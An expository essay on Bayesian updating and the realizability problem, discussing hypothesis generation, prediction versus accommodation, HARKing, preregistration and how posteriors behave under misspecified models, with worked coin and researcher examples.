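# Hypothesis generation, Bayesian updating and the realizability problem

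## What Bayesian updating takes for granted

Bayesian inference is a method of reasoning under uncertainty. A reasoner gives each of several hypotheses a probability and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. The rule for revising them is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on the subject was published posthumously in 1763. Statisticians use the rule to fit models to data, and many philosophers of science treat it as an account of how evidence confirms a theory.

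Bayes' rule applies only to hypotheses already under consideration. A doctor who has narrowed a fever down to malaria or influenza can use a blood test to shift her confidence between the two, but applying Bayes' rule will never add typhoid to her list. She has to think of typhoid, or a colleague has to suggest it. *Hypothesis generation* is any process that brings a hypothesis under consideration. *Bayesian updating* is replacing each hypothesis's probability with its probability given the new evidence. The *separation claim* is that these are distinct tasks, which people can carry out and judge separately. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what updating needs before it can start.

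### Two coins

In *Inadmissible evidence in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers two models of a coin toss. The "fair coin" model gives heads a probability of 1/2, and the "quarter coin" model gives it 1/4. These two models make up the *hypothesis space*, the set of hypotheses to which the reasoner assigns probability.

Before the first toss each hypothesis has a *prior* probability, say 1/2 for each coin. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the observed evidence would have if the hypothesis were true, so when the coin lands heads the fair coin has likelihood 1/2 and the quarter coin 1/4. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule gives it, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

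P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The upright bar reads "given". The denominator, P(E), is the probability of the evidence averaged over the whole hypothesis space, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior. For a first toss of heads it comes to (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/4 × 1/2) = 3/8. The posterior of the fair coin is then 1/4 divided by 3/8, which is 2/3, and the quarter coin keeps the remaining 1/3. These posteriors serve as the priors for the next toss:

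| | Fair coin | Quarter coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After heads | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After heads, heads | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| After heads, heads, tails | 8/11 | 3/11 |

Each head doubles the odds on the fair coin, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3. If 500 of 1,000 tosses land heads, the odds on the fair coin reach about 3 × 10^62 to 1. On the Bayesian account of confirmation that Schwarz describes, evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it makes the hypothesis more probable, so these tosses support the fair coin very strongly.

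Every row of the table adds up to 1, so a toss can only move probability from one coin to the other. If we add a third coin that lands heads three times in four and give it a prior of zero, its posterior will be zero after any run of tosses, because the posterior is the likelihood times the prior, divided by P(E).

Suppose that this third coin is the one on the table, and that 75 of 100 tosses land heads. The result is about 480,000 times as probable under the three-quarter coin as under the fair coin, but the three-quarter coin has a prior of zero, so its posterior is also zero. The fair coin fits the tosses far better than the quarter coin, so the odds between those two rise to about 1.5 × 10^18 to 1, and the reasoner becomes almost certain that the coin is fair. By the definition of support just given, the tosses *support* that hypothesis. The arithmetic is correct, but support of this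 kind is relative to the hypotheses on the list, and the list omitted the true one.

A reasoner might consider the three-quarter coin and give it a prior of zero, or might never think of it, in which case it has no prior at all. The posteriors of the two listed coins are the same either way. If the bias can take any value between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives every single value probability zero, so the point about zeros applies to ranges of values. A range with zero prior probability still has zero probability after any update.

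### Realizability

The last example violated *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment, the one generating the observations, is in the hypothesis space and has a prior probability above zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term in this sense in its survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Misspecification* means that no hypothesis in the space is true.

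Statisticians, learning theorists and game theorists each use a different version of this assumption, and the differences can cause problems when someone applies a result from one field in another.

In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of some parameters. The model is correctly specified if some setting gives exactly the distribution that produced the data. This definition does not involve a prior, so it also applies in non-Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian also needs a prior that does not rule out the true setting. For a continuous parameter, the usual requirement is that every interval around the true value, however narrow, has positive prior probability.

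Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a learner can generalize from examples, starts from a class of prediction rules. In the *realizable* setting, some rule in the class makes no errors, and the learner's task is to find a rule whose error rate is close to zero. The *agnostic* setting drops that assumption, and the learner succeeds if, with high probability, its error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class by no more than some small amount. For example, if the best rule is wrong a third of the time, a learner that is wrong slightly more often has succeeded.

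A statistical model can be correctly specified even when the problem is not realizable in this sense. Suppose a clerk is supposed to label a number "high" if it lies above some threshold, but flips one label in ten at random. Every threshold rule, including the one the clerk was supposed to follow, now makes errors on at least a tenth of the labels, so the problem is not realizable. A statistical model that combines a threshold with an unknown rate of flipping is still correctly specified, because it assigns probabilities to the labels and can therefore account for noise, whereas a threshold rule gives only one answer for each number.

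In game theory, a player's prior over the other players' behavior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives some positive probability to the way they actually behave. Demski and Garrabrant cite a 1993 paper by Kalai and Lehrer for the term. This condition is hard to arrange. In most learning problems, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, realizability may be unrealistic, but one can at least assume it without contradiction. In a game, the assumption itself may be inconsistent, because each player has to predict another predictor. Two players of rock-paper-scissors who are both trying to win cannot both foresee the other's move. And if each tries to predict the other by simulating the other's reasoning step by step, each simulation contains the other and neither finishes.

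Updating is still useful without realizability, because it keeps a guarantee that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Each hypothesis can be treated as an expert who makes forecasts, and its probability as the reasoner's trust in that expert. A forecast's log loss is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to what then happened, so confident mistakes are penalized most. Since P(E) is a sum over the hypotheses, it is at least as large as any one term, P(H) × P(E | H). Taking logarithms, the reasoner's total loss exceeds that of expert H by at most log(1/P(H)). If two coin hypotheses each start with probability 1/2, this limit is one bit (taking logarithms to base 2), however long the run.

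The guarantee is only that the reasoner will predict about as well as the best expert on the list. That is as much as one could reasonably expect if the list includes the true process, but the predictions may be poor if all the experts are. The guarantee also covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, the posterior can swing back and forth forever and the reasoner's probabilities may no longer be calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70 percent need not happen about 70 percent of the time.

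The assumption that the true hypothesis is in the hypothesis space always holds for someone drawing coins from a bag of known coins. Demski and Garrabrant think it is deeply problematic for an agent that wants a hypothesis about the whole world it lives in, because the agent is smaller than that world. A model of the world in every detail would include a model of the agent in every detail, which would already be as big as the agent. They allow that the agent might instead hold the true laws of physics and the true starting conditions in some compact form, and be able to work out only very roughly what follows from them. The true hypothesis would then be in the space, but the agent could not use it as Bayes' rule requires.

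### Logical omniscience

Such an agent lacks *logical omniscience*, the idealized ability to know every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Bayes' rule requires this ability because it takes the likelihoods as given. The likelihood is easy to write down for a coin of known bias, but for a theory of the weather or a conjecture in number theory, working out what probability the hypothesis gives to the evidence may take more computation than the reasoner will ever have. Until the reasoner has that number, it can't tell how much credit the hypothesis deserves. Demski and Garrabrant explain why it works badly to put a prior over mathematical statements and update on each theorem as its proof arrives. By a consequence of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no probability distribution that a computer could calculate is consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. Any prior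 the reasoner could compute therefore leaves out the truth from the start, and its beliefs oscillate as the proofs come in. Assuming logical omniscience also has an odd consequence for hypothesis generation, because an omniscient reasoner never learns anything by thinking. If a physicist spends a year developing a new theory without collecting new data, the formalism can't represent what she has done, since an ideal Bayesian would have had the theory and all its consequences from the beginning.

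Demski and Garrabrant consider it obvious that a realistic agent must be able to think of new possibilities, which means that its earlier self could not have planned for all of them. The formalism described so far has no step in which the agent thinks of a new possibility.

### The exchange on LessWrong

In 2019 two commenters on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, came upon this gap while discussing *Forum participation as a research strategy*, a post that recommends commenting on other people's work as a productive way to do research. One broadly agreed but defended traditional research, arguing that hours spent gathering data often settle questions that argument cannot. For example, a census can settle a debate about a city's population. This commenter also distrusted HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). The other thought armchair reasoning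 was underrated and doubted that a difference in evidence could explain a case like Einstein's, since he had the same data as other physicists of his day.

That doubt led the second commenter to propose treating the search for hypotheses as a separate task from Bayesian updating. This is the separation claim, put as a recommendation about how to analyse good reasoning. The same person may do both tasks, but the commenter wanted separate accounts of how people find hypotheses and how they weigh them.

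The same commenter linked the proposal to realizability, saying that someone who searches a hypothesis space is "realizing" a particular hypothesis on the fly, which is not how formal Bayesian updating is supposed to work. "Realizing" here means starting to use a hypothesis that previously played no part in the reasoning, whereas realizability concerns whether the truth was in the hypothesis space from the beginning. Someone could accept this claim about the formalism and still think that the formalism is the right ideal and that real reasoners fall short of it.

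The commenter added in parentheses that deep learning does work this way. In deep learning, an algorithm trains a neural network with many layers by adjusting its numerical weights, step by step, to reduce its errors on examples. The commenter gave no argument for the remark and did not say what should count as a hypothesis in a network. The remark is most naturally read as saying that training creates hypotheses along the way, whereas a Bayesian would shift probability among hypotheses that were there from the start. This claim depends more on facts about actual machines than any other in the exchange.

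The defender of traditional research replied that Bayesian updating works badly for a reasoner who lacks the full hypothesis space, so a reasoner who *knows* that the space is incomplete should not try to approximate Bayesian updating over the hypotheses they have. This conclusion is much stronger than the proposal it answered. One can hold that search and updating are separate tasks and still advise people to update as best they can on the hypotheses they have. The advocate of separation was inclined to give that advice, and objected that the right hypothesis is almost never in anyone's space. The advocate added that updating seems to fail gracefully as long as the model includes a noise parameter with a reasonably wide prior, because a reasoner faced with data that no hypothesis fits will conclude that there is a lot of noise. The defender responded with a betting game in which a reasoner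 who considers only the possible biases of a coin keeps losing money. The defender granted that noise parameters can help, but knew of no general way to use them to prevent such losses.

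## Whether the origin of a hypothesis bears on its credibility

The proposal to treat search and updating as separate tasks can mean several things. On the *conceptual* reading, where a hypothesis came from and how probable it is are different questions. The *normative* reading adds that we should judge the answers by different standards, a search by whether it finds good candidates with reasonable effort and an assessment by whether its probabilities fit the evidence. On the *computational* reading, independent procedures can carry out the two tasks, so someone could replace the search procedure without changing the assessment procedure.

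Someone can accept the conceptual claim and still reject the computational one. A chess player asks which moves are worth considering and how good each of them is. These are different questions, but she may be unable to answer the first without already judging, at least roughly, how good the moves are.

If the standards for assessing a hypothesis have nothing to do with search, as the normative claim holds, then the source of a hypothesis should make no difference to how strongly the evidence supports it. A blood test result should support typhoid equally whether the doctor with the feverish patient thought of it because a colleague suggested it or because she had read a novel about an epidemic the night before.

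### Discovery and justification

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the reasoning that leads us to a hypothesis *abduction*. In his *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), he explained that when an event defies our expectations, we feel the need of a new idea that would connect the surprise with our earlier experience, so we frame a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction* quotes him as saying elsewhere that abduction "is the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". Philosophers now mostly use the word instead for a way of assessing hypotheses by how well they explain the evidence.

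According to The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), Peirce held that abduction, the reasoning by which we find hypotheses, has its own kind of correctness, which cannot be reduced to the validity of a deduction or the strength of an induction. This is the separation claim in its normative sense, with standards for finding hypotheses as well as for justifying them. The encyclopedia adds that it is unclear whether Peirce ever argued convincingly for this view.

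In *Experience and Prediction*, the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach (1938) distinguished the *context of discovery*, in which a thinker arrives at a result, from the *context of justification*, in which the thinker presents it to others with reasons. Philosophers still use his terms, but the idea is much older, as Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*. Later readers often took Reichenbach to be separating facts about how scientists think from norms about how they ought to think. *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts* points out that he did not call his distinction normative and introduced it to explain a task of epistemology that he called descriptive.

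In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Karl Popper held that how someone comes up with a new idea is a question for psychologists, and that the logic of science begins only once there is an idea to test.

The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson objected in the late 1950s that this left out some of the reasoning scientists do. A scientist can have good reasons to suggest a hypothesis well before having good reasons to accept it. In one of Hanson's examples, Johannes Kepler had found that Mars moves in an ellipse, and the likeness between planets gave him a reason to propose that Jupiter does too, before he had checked Jupiter's positions.

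A Bayesian can accommodate Hanson's example fairly easily by saying that the likeness between planets raised the prior probability of an elliptical orbit for Jupiter. A reason for suggesting a hypothesis would then be the same kind of reason as any other for believing it, only weaker. The example shows that scientists reason before they test, but it doesn't show that the origin of a hypothesis matters to someone who already knows all the relevant reasons.

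### The argument from Bayes' rule

The case for ignoring origins is short:

1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis depends only on priors and likelihoods.
2. Neither a prior nor a likelihood contains any term for when or how someone conceived the hypothesis.
3. So the origin of a hypothesis has no bearing on its posterior probability.

This conclusion takes a side in an old dispute. A hypothesis *predicts* an observation if its author formed it without using that observation, and *accommodates* the observation if the author built it to fit. *Predictivism* is the view that predictions support a hypothesis more strongly than accommodations do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an early debate on this between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century. Whewell maintained that a theory cannot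 correctly predict a surprising result by chance. Mill thought that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921 and explained why predictivism looks plausible. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other ground for it, and two grounds support a hypothesis better than one. If the hypothesis was only a guess, Keynes argued, proposing it before seeing the data adds nothing to its value.

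Some philosophers have held that evidence never supports a hypothesis built to fit it. Colin Howson refuted this with an example. Suppose we draw 1,000 tickets from an urn, replacing each one before the next draw, and 300 are black. We then propose that the share of black tickets in the urn is within three percentage points of 30 percent. We took the hypothesis from the draws, and they still support it strongly. (This sets aside the problem of old evidence, which is that evidence a reasoner is already certain of cannot raise any probability.) Deborah Mayo makes a similar point with a list of test scores from one class. If we calculate the average and propose that the class average is that number, our hypothesis was bound to fit the scores whatever they were, but it could not have fitted them if it were false.

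These examples show that building a hypothesis from the data need not weaken it, but they do not show that origins are always irrelevant. The step from the second premise to the conclusion is weak because, although Bayes' rule has no separate term for the origin of a hypothesis, the evidence E can include facts about origins.

The evidence must include facts about a hypothesis's origin if the reasoner has learned them. Okasha and Thébault, in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive inference?*, stress that updating requires the reasoner to use the logically strongest thing she has learned. In their example, five dinner guests leave their hats on pegs, and the theory is that everyone will go home with someone else's hat. An observer outside the door finds that each of the first four guests has taken someone else's hat, which raises the probability of the theory. But suppose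 she also sees that guests 1 and 2 have swapped hats, and so have guests 3 and 4. The fifth guest must then have his own hat, so the theory is false. If she updated only on "four guests have the wrong hat", she would become more confident in a theory she could refute.

A reader who knows that a hypothesis fits the data and that someone announced it beforehand should update on both facts. The likelihood of the second fact is the probability that this person would have announced this hypothesis if it were true.

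Patrick Maher's thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how large the effect can be. Two people announce the same sequence of 100 coin tosses, with no visible pattern, ending in heads. One has already watched the first 99 tosses and guesses only the last. The other announces all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's forecast of heads much more. Maher's explanation is that she probably has a reliable method. The probability of getting 99 tosses right by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10^29, so even someone who initially put the chance that she had a reliable method at one in a billion should now be almost certain that she has one.

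In Marc Lange's version of the example, the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We then trust the two forecasts about equally, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. The history of a forecast matters most when we can't tell from its content why anyone would believe it.

### Alice and Bob

In the LessWrong exchange, the defender of traditional research used two imaginary researchers to explain the problem with hypothesizing after the results are known. Alice chooses a hypothesis to fit an experimental result she has already seen, while Bob chooses his before running the experiment and then finds that the result fits. The defender argued that Alice may have picked more or less at random from the many hypotheses that fit, whereas Bob's success is a sign that he had good grounds for his choice.

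To find out how much this matters, suppose there are M hypotheses, of which exactly one is true, and that an outsider finds them all equally probable. After the experiment, N of them fit the data, including the true one. Alice and Bob each pick the true hypothesis by skill with probability g. Failing that, each picks at random, Alice from the N hypotheses that fit and Bob from all M. Alice is then right with probability

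g + (1 − g)/N

Before the experiment, Bob is right with probability g + (1 − g)/M. His pick turns out to fit the data with probability g + (1 − g)N/M. The true hypothesis always fits, so the probability that Bob is right, given that his pick fits, is the first of these numbers divided by the second:

[g + (1 − g)/M] / [g + (1 − g)N/M]

With 1,024 hypotheses the results are:

| Hypotheses that fit (N) | Skill (g) | Alice is right | Bob is right, if his pick fits |
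|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 512 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

If neither of them has any skill, each is right with probability 1/N and the order makes no difference, as Keynes held. If they have some skill, Bob is more likely to be right, and the size of his advantage depends on how hard the test was. A test that only 16 hypotheses pass rules out most lucky guesses, while one that half the hypotheses pass provides little evidence.

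Whether the hypothesis or the data came first matters because the outsider has different evidence in the two cases. This answers the advocate of separation, who asked why the order should matter when multiplying a prior by a likelihood gives the same result either way. Any one of the 16 hypotheses that fit had odds of 1 to 1,023 before the experiment, and the data multiply those odds by about 68, whoever proposed the hypothesis. The researcher's choice of that hypothesis is further evidence. Bob would have named it with probability 0.101 if it were true and 0.0009 if it were false, so his choice multiplies the odds by about 115. Alice's choice multiplies them by only 2.8, because she was choosing from only 16 hypotheses and would have landed on this one fairly often even without skill.

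We can also get Bob's figure by first calculating the probability that he chose by skill, given that his pick passed. That probability is g / [g + (1 − g)N/M]. It rises from 0.10 to 0.88 if 16 hypotheses fit, but only to 0.18 if 512 fit. Substituting this value for g in Alice's formula gives exactly Bob's probability of being right. In this model, then, the order matters only as evidence of the proposer's skill.

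Alice's way of working is still more likely than Bob's to find the true hypothesis. If 16 hypotheses fit the data, about 156 of 1,000 people who work like Alice will choose the true one. Only about 101 of 1,000 people who work like Bob will, because they have to choose without seeing the data. But the experiment rules out the hypotheses of all but about 114 of the people who work like Bob, and most of those 114 are right.

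### HARKing and preregistration

The psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the word "HARKing" (hypothesizing after the results are known) and defined it in *HARKing* (1998) as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. By this definition, Alice has done nothing wrong if she says when she chose her hypothesis. If she claims to have chosen it beforehand, as Bob did, a reader may give a probability of 0.88 to a hypothesis that deserves 0.16.

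Mohseni, in *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription*, gives a Bayesian diagnosis along these lines and rejects some of the usual ones. Critics often complain that HARKing makes false positives exceed the promised limit. A researcher who tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. If she reports only that one, readers will think she ran a single test. Mohseni grants this, but argues that readers want to know the *false discovery rate*, the share of reported positive findings that are false.

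Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate hypotheses are true, and a test passes 80 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. The test will pass 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones. A researcher who picks one of these 125 at random, after seeing the data, will report something false 36 percent of the time. A researcher who picks one of the original 1,000 at random, and reports it only if it passes, will also be wrong in 36 percent of her reports. Mohseni shows that HARKing cannot make findings less reliable when the prior odds are equal.

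The difference comes from the prior odds. If the hypotheses that researchers choose in advance are true half the time, the same test gives a false discovery rate of only about 6 percent, and HARKing is less reliable by comparison. But researchers who want to publish something startling might choose improbable hypotheses in advance and switch to more probable ones after seeing the results. Mohseni's analysis implies that HARKing would then make the findings more reliable. Mohseni still does not defend the practice, because it hides information that readers could use.

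How much harm HARKing has done is a separate, empirical question. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin reviewed twelve costs that Kerr had proposed and found that they were misconceived, wrongly attributed to HARKing, lacking in evidence, or didn't account for safeguards such as peer review and public data. Rubin thinks it premature to conclude that HARKing has led to low replication rates in science. On the arithmetic alone, that seems fair, because the size of the effect depends on how good researchers' advance guesses are, and few people have tried to measure that.

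*Preregistration* means putting a hypothesis and a plan of analysis on public record before collecting the data. In the model, it lets a reader verify someone's claim to be in Bob's position. The advocate of separation proposed that preregistration works because it forces researchers to be honest about what they knew beforehand. The calculation supports this, provided that the researchers knew something and the test was demanding. A researcher who registers a forecast that a drug's effect will be positive rather than negative has set a test that about half of all guesses would pass, so its success gives little reason to trust the particular theory she derived it from.

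The advocate also posed a dilemma about whether someone who sees only the code for an experiment could guess which hypothesis it is meant to test. If the guess is easy, HARKing should be easy to catch, because the published hypothesis won't match the code. If the guess is hard, the data could support several hypotheses equally well, and it is unclear why the registered one should be more credible. In the Alice and Bob model the guess is hard, because 16 hypotheses remain consistent with the data. The registered hypothesis is still more credible than the others, because it was chosen by someone with a one-in-ten chance of knowing the answer. The data alone would have given it a probability of 1/16.

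Timing can also favor accommodation. A researcher who has staked her reputation on a prediction has a motive to tamper with the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Finnur Dellsén's argument that accommodated data are less likely to be fabricated and therefore make the hypothesis more credible. Whether this outweighs the evidence of skill varies from case to case.

### Are Alice and Bob equally skilled?

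The calculation gives Alice and Bob the same skill, g, but there is little reason to expect that in practice. Alice has seen the data, and a surprising result can lead a good researcher to an idea she would not have had otherwise. If Bob's skill is 0.10 and his hypothesis passes the test, Alice would need a skill of 0.88 to match him when 16 hypotheses fit the data, but only 0.18 when 512 fit. So if the test was easy, a modest benefit from having seen the data is enough to cancel Bob's advantage.

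Seeing the data can also make a hypothesis worse. Peter Lipton argued that a scientist who has to accommodate an awkward result may make her theory contrived without noticing. Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When some things were found to gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober worked out a statistical version of this worry. Real data contain measurement errors, so a theory that fits them perfectly has probably fitted some of the errors too, which statisticians call *overfitting*. Hitchcock and Sober use a score that Hirotugu Akaike devised to estimate how well a model will predict new data. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model's best-fitting version gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. An extra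 parameter therefore improves the score only if it raises the log probability by more than one.

If we can calculate this score for both theories, Hitchcock and Sober see no reason to ask which theorist had seen the data. If we do not know the theories, or how they were built, a successful prediction is a sign that the theorist did not overfit, so we can use a theory's history instead of inspecting its contents.

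Researchers also choose whether to make predictions, and that choice may reveal something about their skill. Kahn, Landsburg and Stockman's *The Positive Economics of Methodology* uses a simple model of research to cover both the timing of theory and observation and the incentives that shape it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, the same economists argued in 1990 that successful predictions are a sign of a "talented" scientist. If confident researchers are more willing to predict, and their confidence is well founded, then Bob's g was higher than Alice's before anyone ran the experiment. But if journals reward bold predictions and ignore failed ones, many unskilled researchers will have reason to make them too.

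g could mean that one researcher in ten always picks the truth and the rest guess, or that every researcher has a one-in-ten chance of seeing the truth on each occasion. The formulas are the same either way. Bob's success should make us trust his next hypothesis too under the first assumption, but not under the second, where everyone has the same skill and Bob happened to exercise it this time. The defender of traditional research leaned toward the second view. Asked whether an excellent researcher could get away with HARKing, the defender would give such a person only a little more attention and would still want an experiment, because good judgment about one question doesn't imply good judgment about another. The defender called this an empirical belief and was not confident in it.

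The central issue in an older LessWrong discussion, *Friedman's Prediction vs. Explanation*, was how much a reader can learn from a theory's contents. In its example, one scientist forms a theory after ten experiments and correctly predicts the next ten, while another forms a theory after seeing all twenty. The theories disagree about the twenty-first. The commenter Peter de Blanc held that "theories screen off the theorists", meaning that facts about the scientists add nothing once we know what the theories are. Before reading the theories, though, he would still expect the earlier one to be right. Another commenter replied that a baseball expert's forecast can reasonably raise the confidence of a listener who already knows something about baseball.

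The two positions are compatible. If a reader can work out everything the scientist knew, she learns nothing new from the scientist's endorsement. In the Alice and Bob model, this means g is zero, since g measures how far the researcher's judgment goes beyond the outsider's. Few readers of a scientific paper can do this. Roger White argues that even the scientific community as a whole cannot, because nobody fully knows how reliable its instruments and principles of judgment are, and each successful prediction is some further evidence about their reliability.

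In all these cases, the basis on which someone backed the hypothesis is what counts. Eric Barnes builds his account of prediction on this. He asks whether a scientist gave a theory a high probability without relying on the observation in question, and he considers it a mistake to ask how she came to think of it. Even if Bob's hypothesis came to him in a dream, his success counts in full if he publicly backed it for good reasons and the test was hard. Barnes can therefore accept predictivism and still keep the traditional distinction between discovery and justification.

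### Priors for new ideas and the work behind a likelihood

Sara Aronowitz thinks that the origin of an idea matters more directly. In *The Problem of New Theories*, she observes that people reach some theories by careful steps, as Kepler may have done by building up a physical theory through analogies, and others on a whim or by chance. If some new theories are things we learn, she argues, then how we fit a new theory into our beliefs should depend partly on where it came from. Bayesians do not generally treat acquiring theories as part of rationality, so she suspects that they may be unable to say how to fit a new one into our beliefs.

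Her objection is about the thinker's own prior, whereas the Alice and Bob example was about an outsider's view of someone else's choice. A Bayesian might again reply that the origin is evidence. If my analogies have usually led me to something true, I have reason to give a higher prior to an idea that came from one. This reply works when the thinker has a track record. It helps less when the idea is so new that she had no probabilities connecting it with anything else, because then she cannot get its prior by updating.

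Richard Ngo's essay *Against strong bayesianism* shows what happens if one takes the reply too literally. The essay argues against the view that Bayesian reasoning is the ideal which all good reasoning approximates. In a dialogue, a literal-minded skeptic says it has just occurred to him that the universe contains exactly a googolplex of atoms. He asks whether he should update on having had the thought, since a higher power may have planted it so that he could learn the truth. His Bayesian friend can only tell him that such evidence isn't worth tracking and that he needs common sense to know when it is. The formalism allows the origin of any thought to count as evidence, but real reasoners have to decide which origins to consider.

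The skeptic also asks why he should test hypotheses by making predictions, since an ideal Bayesian can just update when the data arrive. The friend answers that predictions keep biased people from explaining everything after the fact. That is a good reason, but the case of Alice and Bob shows another. Even if Bob were unbiased and gained nothing from making predictions, they would still help his readers, because his readers do not share his prior and have to judge how far to trust it.

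Ngo's broader objection is that an ideal Bayesian does nothing we would recognize as thinking. It simulates every possible universe, much as a gigantic lookup table could behave intelligently without reasoning. If Ngo is right, we can't learn much from the ideal about whether people search for hypotheses and assess them by separate procedures, because a reasoner that starts with every hypothesis doesn't search for any.

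Computational separation is easiest to see in certain search algorithms, where one part suggests the next hypothesis according to a proposal distribution (a set of probabilities for what to suggest) and another part scores it. The scoring part must be able to calculate a likelihood for any hypothesis it receives. The LessWrong writer Max H, in *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, argues that for people, estimating likelihoods is most of the work. To judge how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, one has to understand the hypothesis well enough to imagine a world in which it holds and work out what else would be true there. This is easy for a coin, but Max H thinks that many people, including those who first proposed the main competing theories, often can't do it for someone else's theory about how a technology will develop.

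Max H uses the example of a murder mystery. A detective can list everyone in the house, which gives her a complete set of hypotheses in a limited sense. But until she has some idea of how anyone could have committed the murder, she can't say how probable the evidence would be if the butler did it. She can test "the butler did it" only once she has found the weapon or the time of death and learned which stories about the butler are possible, so she is still building the hypothesis when she begins to weigh it.

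## What happens when the true hypothesis is missing

The detective in the murder mystery had a complete list of suspects. If the murderer had been an outsider, everyone on her list would be innocent, but updating by Bayes' rule would still shift her confidence among them with every clue. In most cases, her confidence would end up on the resident whose guilt would make the clues least surprising on average.

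### The closest model

The coin in the earlier example lands heads three times in four, but only the fair coin and the quarter coin are on the list. We can measure the odds between them in bits by taking base-2 logarithms. Each head adds 1 bit in favor of the fair coin, and each tail subtracts 0.585 bits. Since three tosses in four are heads, the fair coin gains about 0.60 bits per toss on average.

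The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* tells us which hypothesis will win in this way. For a true process p and a hypothesis q it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. It is the average extra log loss from predicting with q when p produces the data. The fair coin's divergence from the three-quarter coin is 0.19 bits per toss and the quarter coin's is 0.79, and the difference between them is the 0.60 bits we have just found. If the observations are independent, the law of large numbers makes the log odds between any two hypotheses grow in proportion to the number of observations, at a rate equal to the difference between their divergences. On a finite list where one hypothesis has the smallest divergence, its posterior therefore approaches 1. That hypothesis is the *closest model*.

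Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior over a continuous parameter is eventually confined to a set of values, which may have more than one member. He also gave an example in which the posterior never converges within that set. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the analysis to models with infinitely many parameters and found conditions under which the posterior concentrates near the values with the smallest divergence.

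Even when the posterior concentrates on the closest model, its spread can misstate the remaining uncertainty. A 95 percent *credible interval* is a range that has a posterior probability of 95 percent. If a reasonably smooth model is correctly specified and the sample is large, such intervals also contain the true value in about 95 percent of repeated samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that this second property need not hold when the model is wrong, because the intervals are centered on the closest value but may have the wrong width.

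In their example, a statistician estimates an average and assumes that the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, when it is really σ. From n measurements she calculates a 95 percent interval of 1.96/√n on either side of her estimate. The estimate scatters in proportion to σ, so the interval should have been σ times as wide. If σ is 3, her interval contains the true average only 49 percent of the time, and if σ is 10, only 16 percent. If σ is 1/2, it almost always does, but it is twice as wide as it needs to be. More measurements don't help, because the interval and the scatter shrink at the same rate. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a wrong model generally does not.

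The closest model can also depend on where the data come from. Suppose y is the square of x and a learner considers only straight lines. With data spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and is never off by more than about 0.17 over that range. With data only from between 0.9 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1.9 and predicts −0.90 at x = 0, where the truth is 0. This matters for a learner that chooses its own experiments, because it uses the wrong model twice, first to pick the data and then to interpret them. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) splits such a learner's error into the error of the best available model, the error in estimating that model, and a term for how far these two errors point in the same direction, which increases the total when they do. Standard methods for choosing informative experiments ignore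 this third term. In the paper's experiments, a method that accounted for it, and also favored data resembling the cases the learner would later face, did better.

### What survives and what is lost

The reasoner does keep the guarantee described earlier, that its total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most log(1/P(h)). This covers a reasoner who forecasts the first observation, updates, forecasts the second, and so on, because the probabilities it gave to what happened multiply to the probability that it gave at the start to the whole sequence:

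P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = P(x₁, …, xₙ)

The limit does not depend on the true process, so it holds whatever produces the data.

But people often want more from a hypothesis than forecasts of the next observation. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, besides oscillation and poor calibration, estimates of an average may be arbitrarily bad, estimates of hidden quantities may be bad, and attempts to identify causes may fail.

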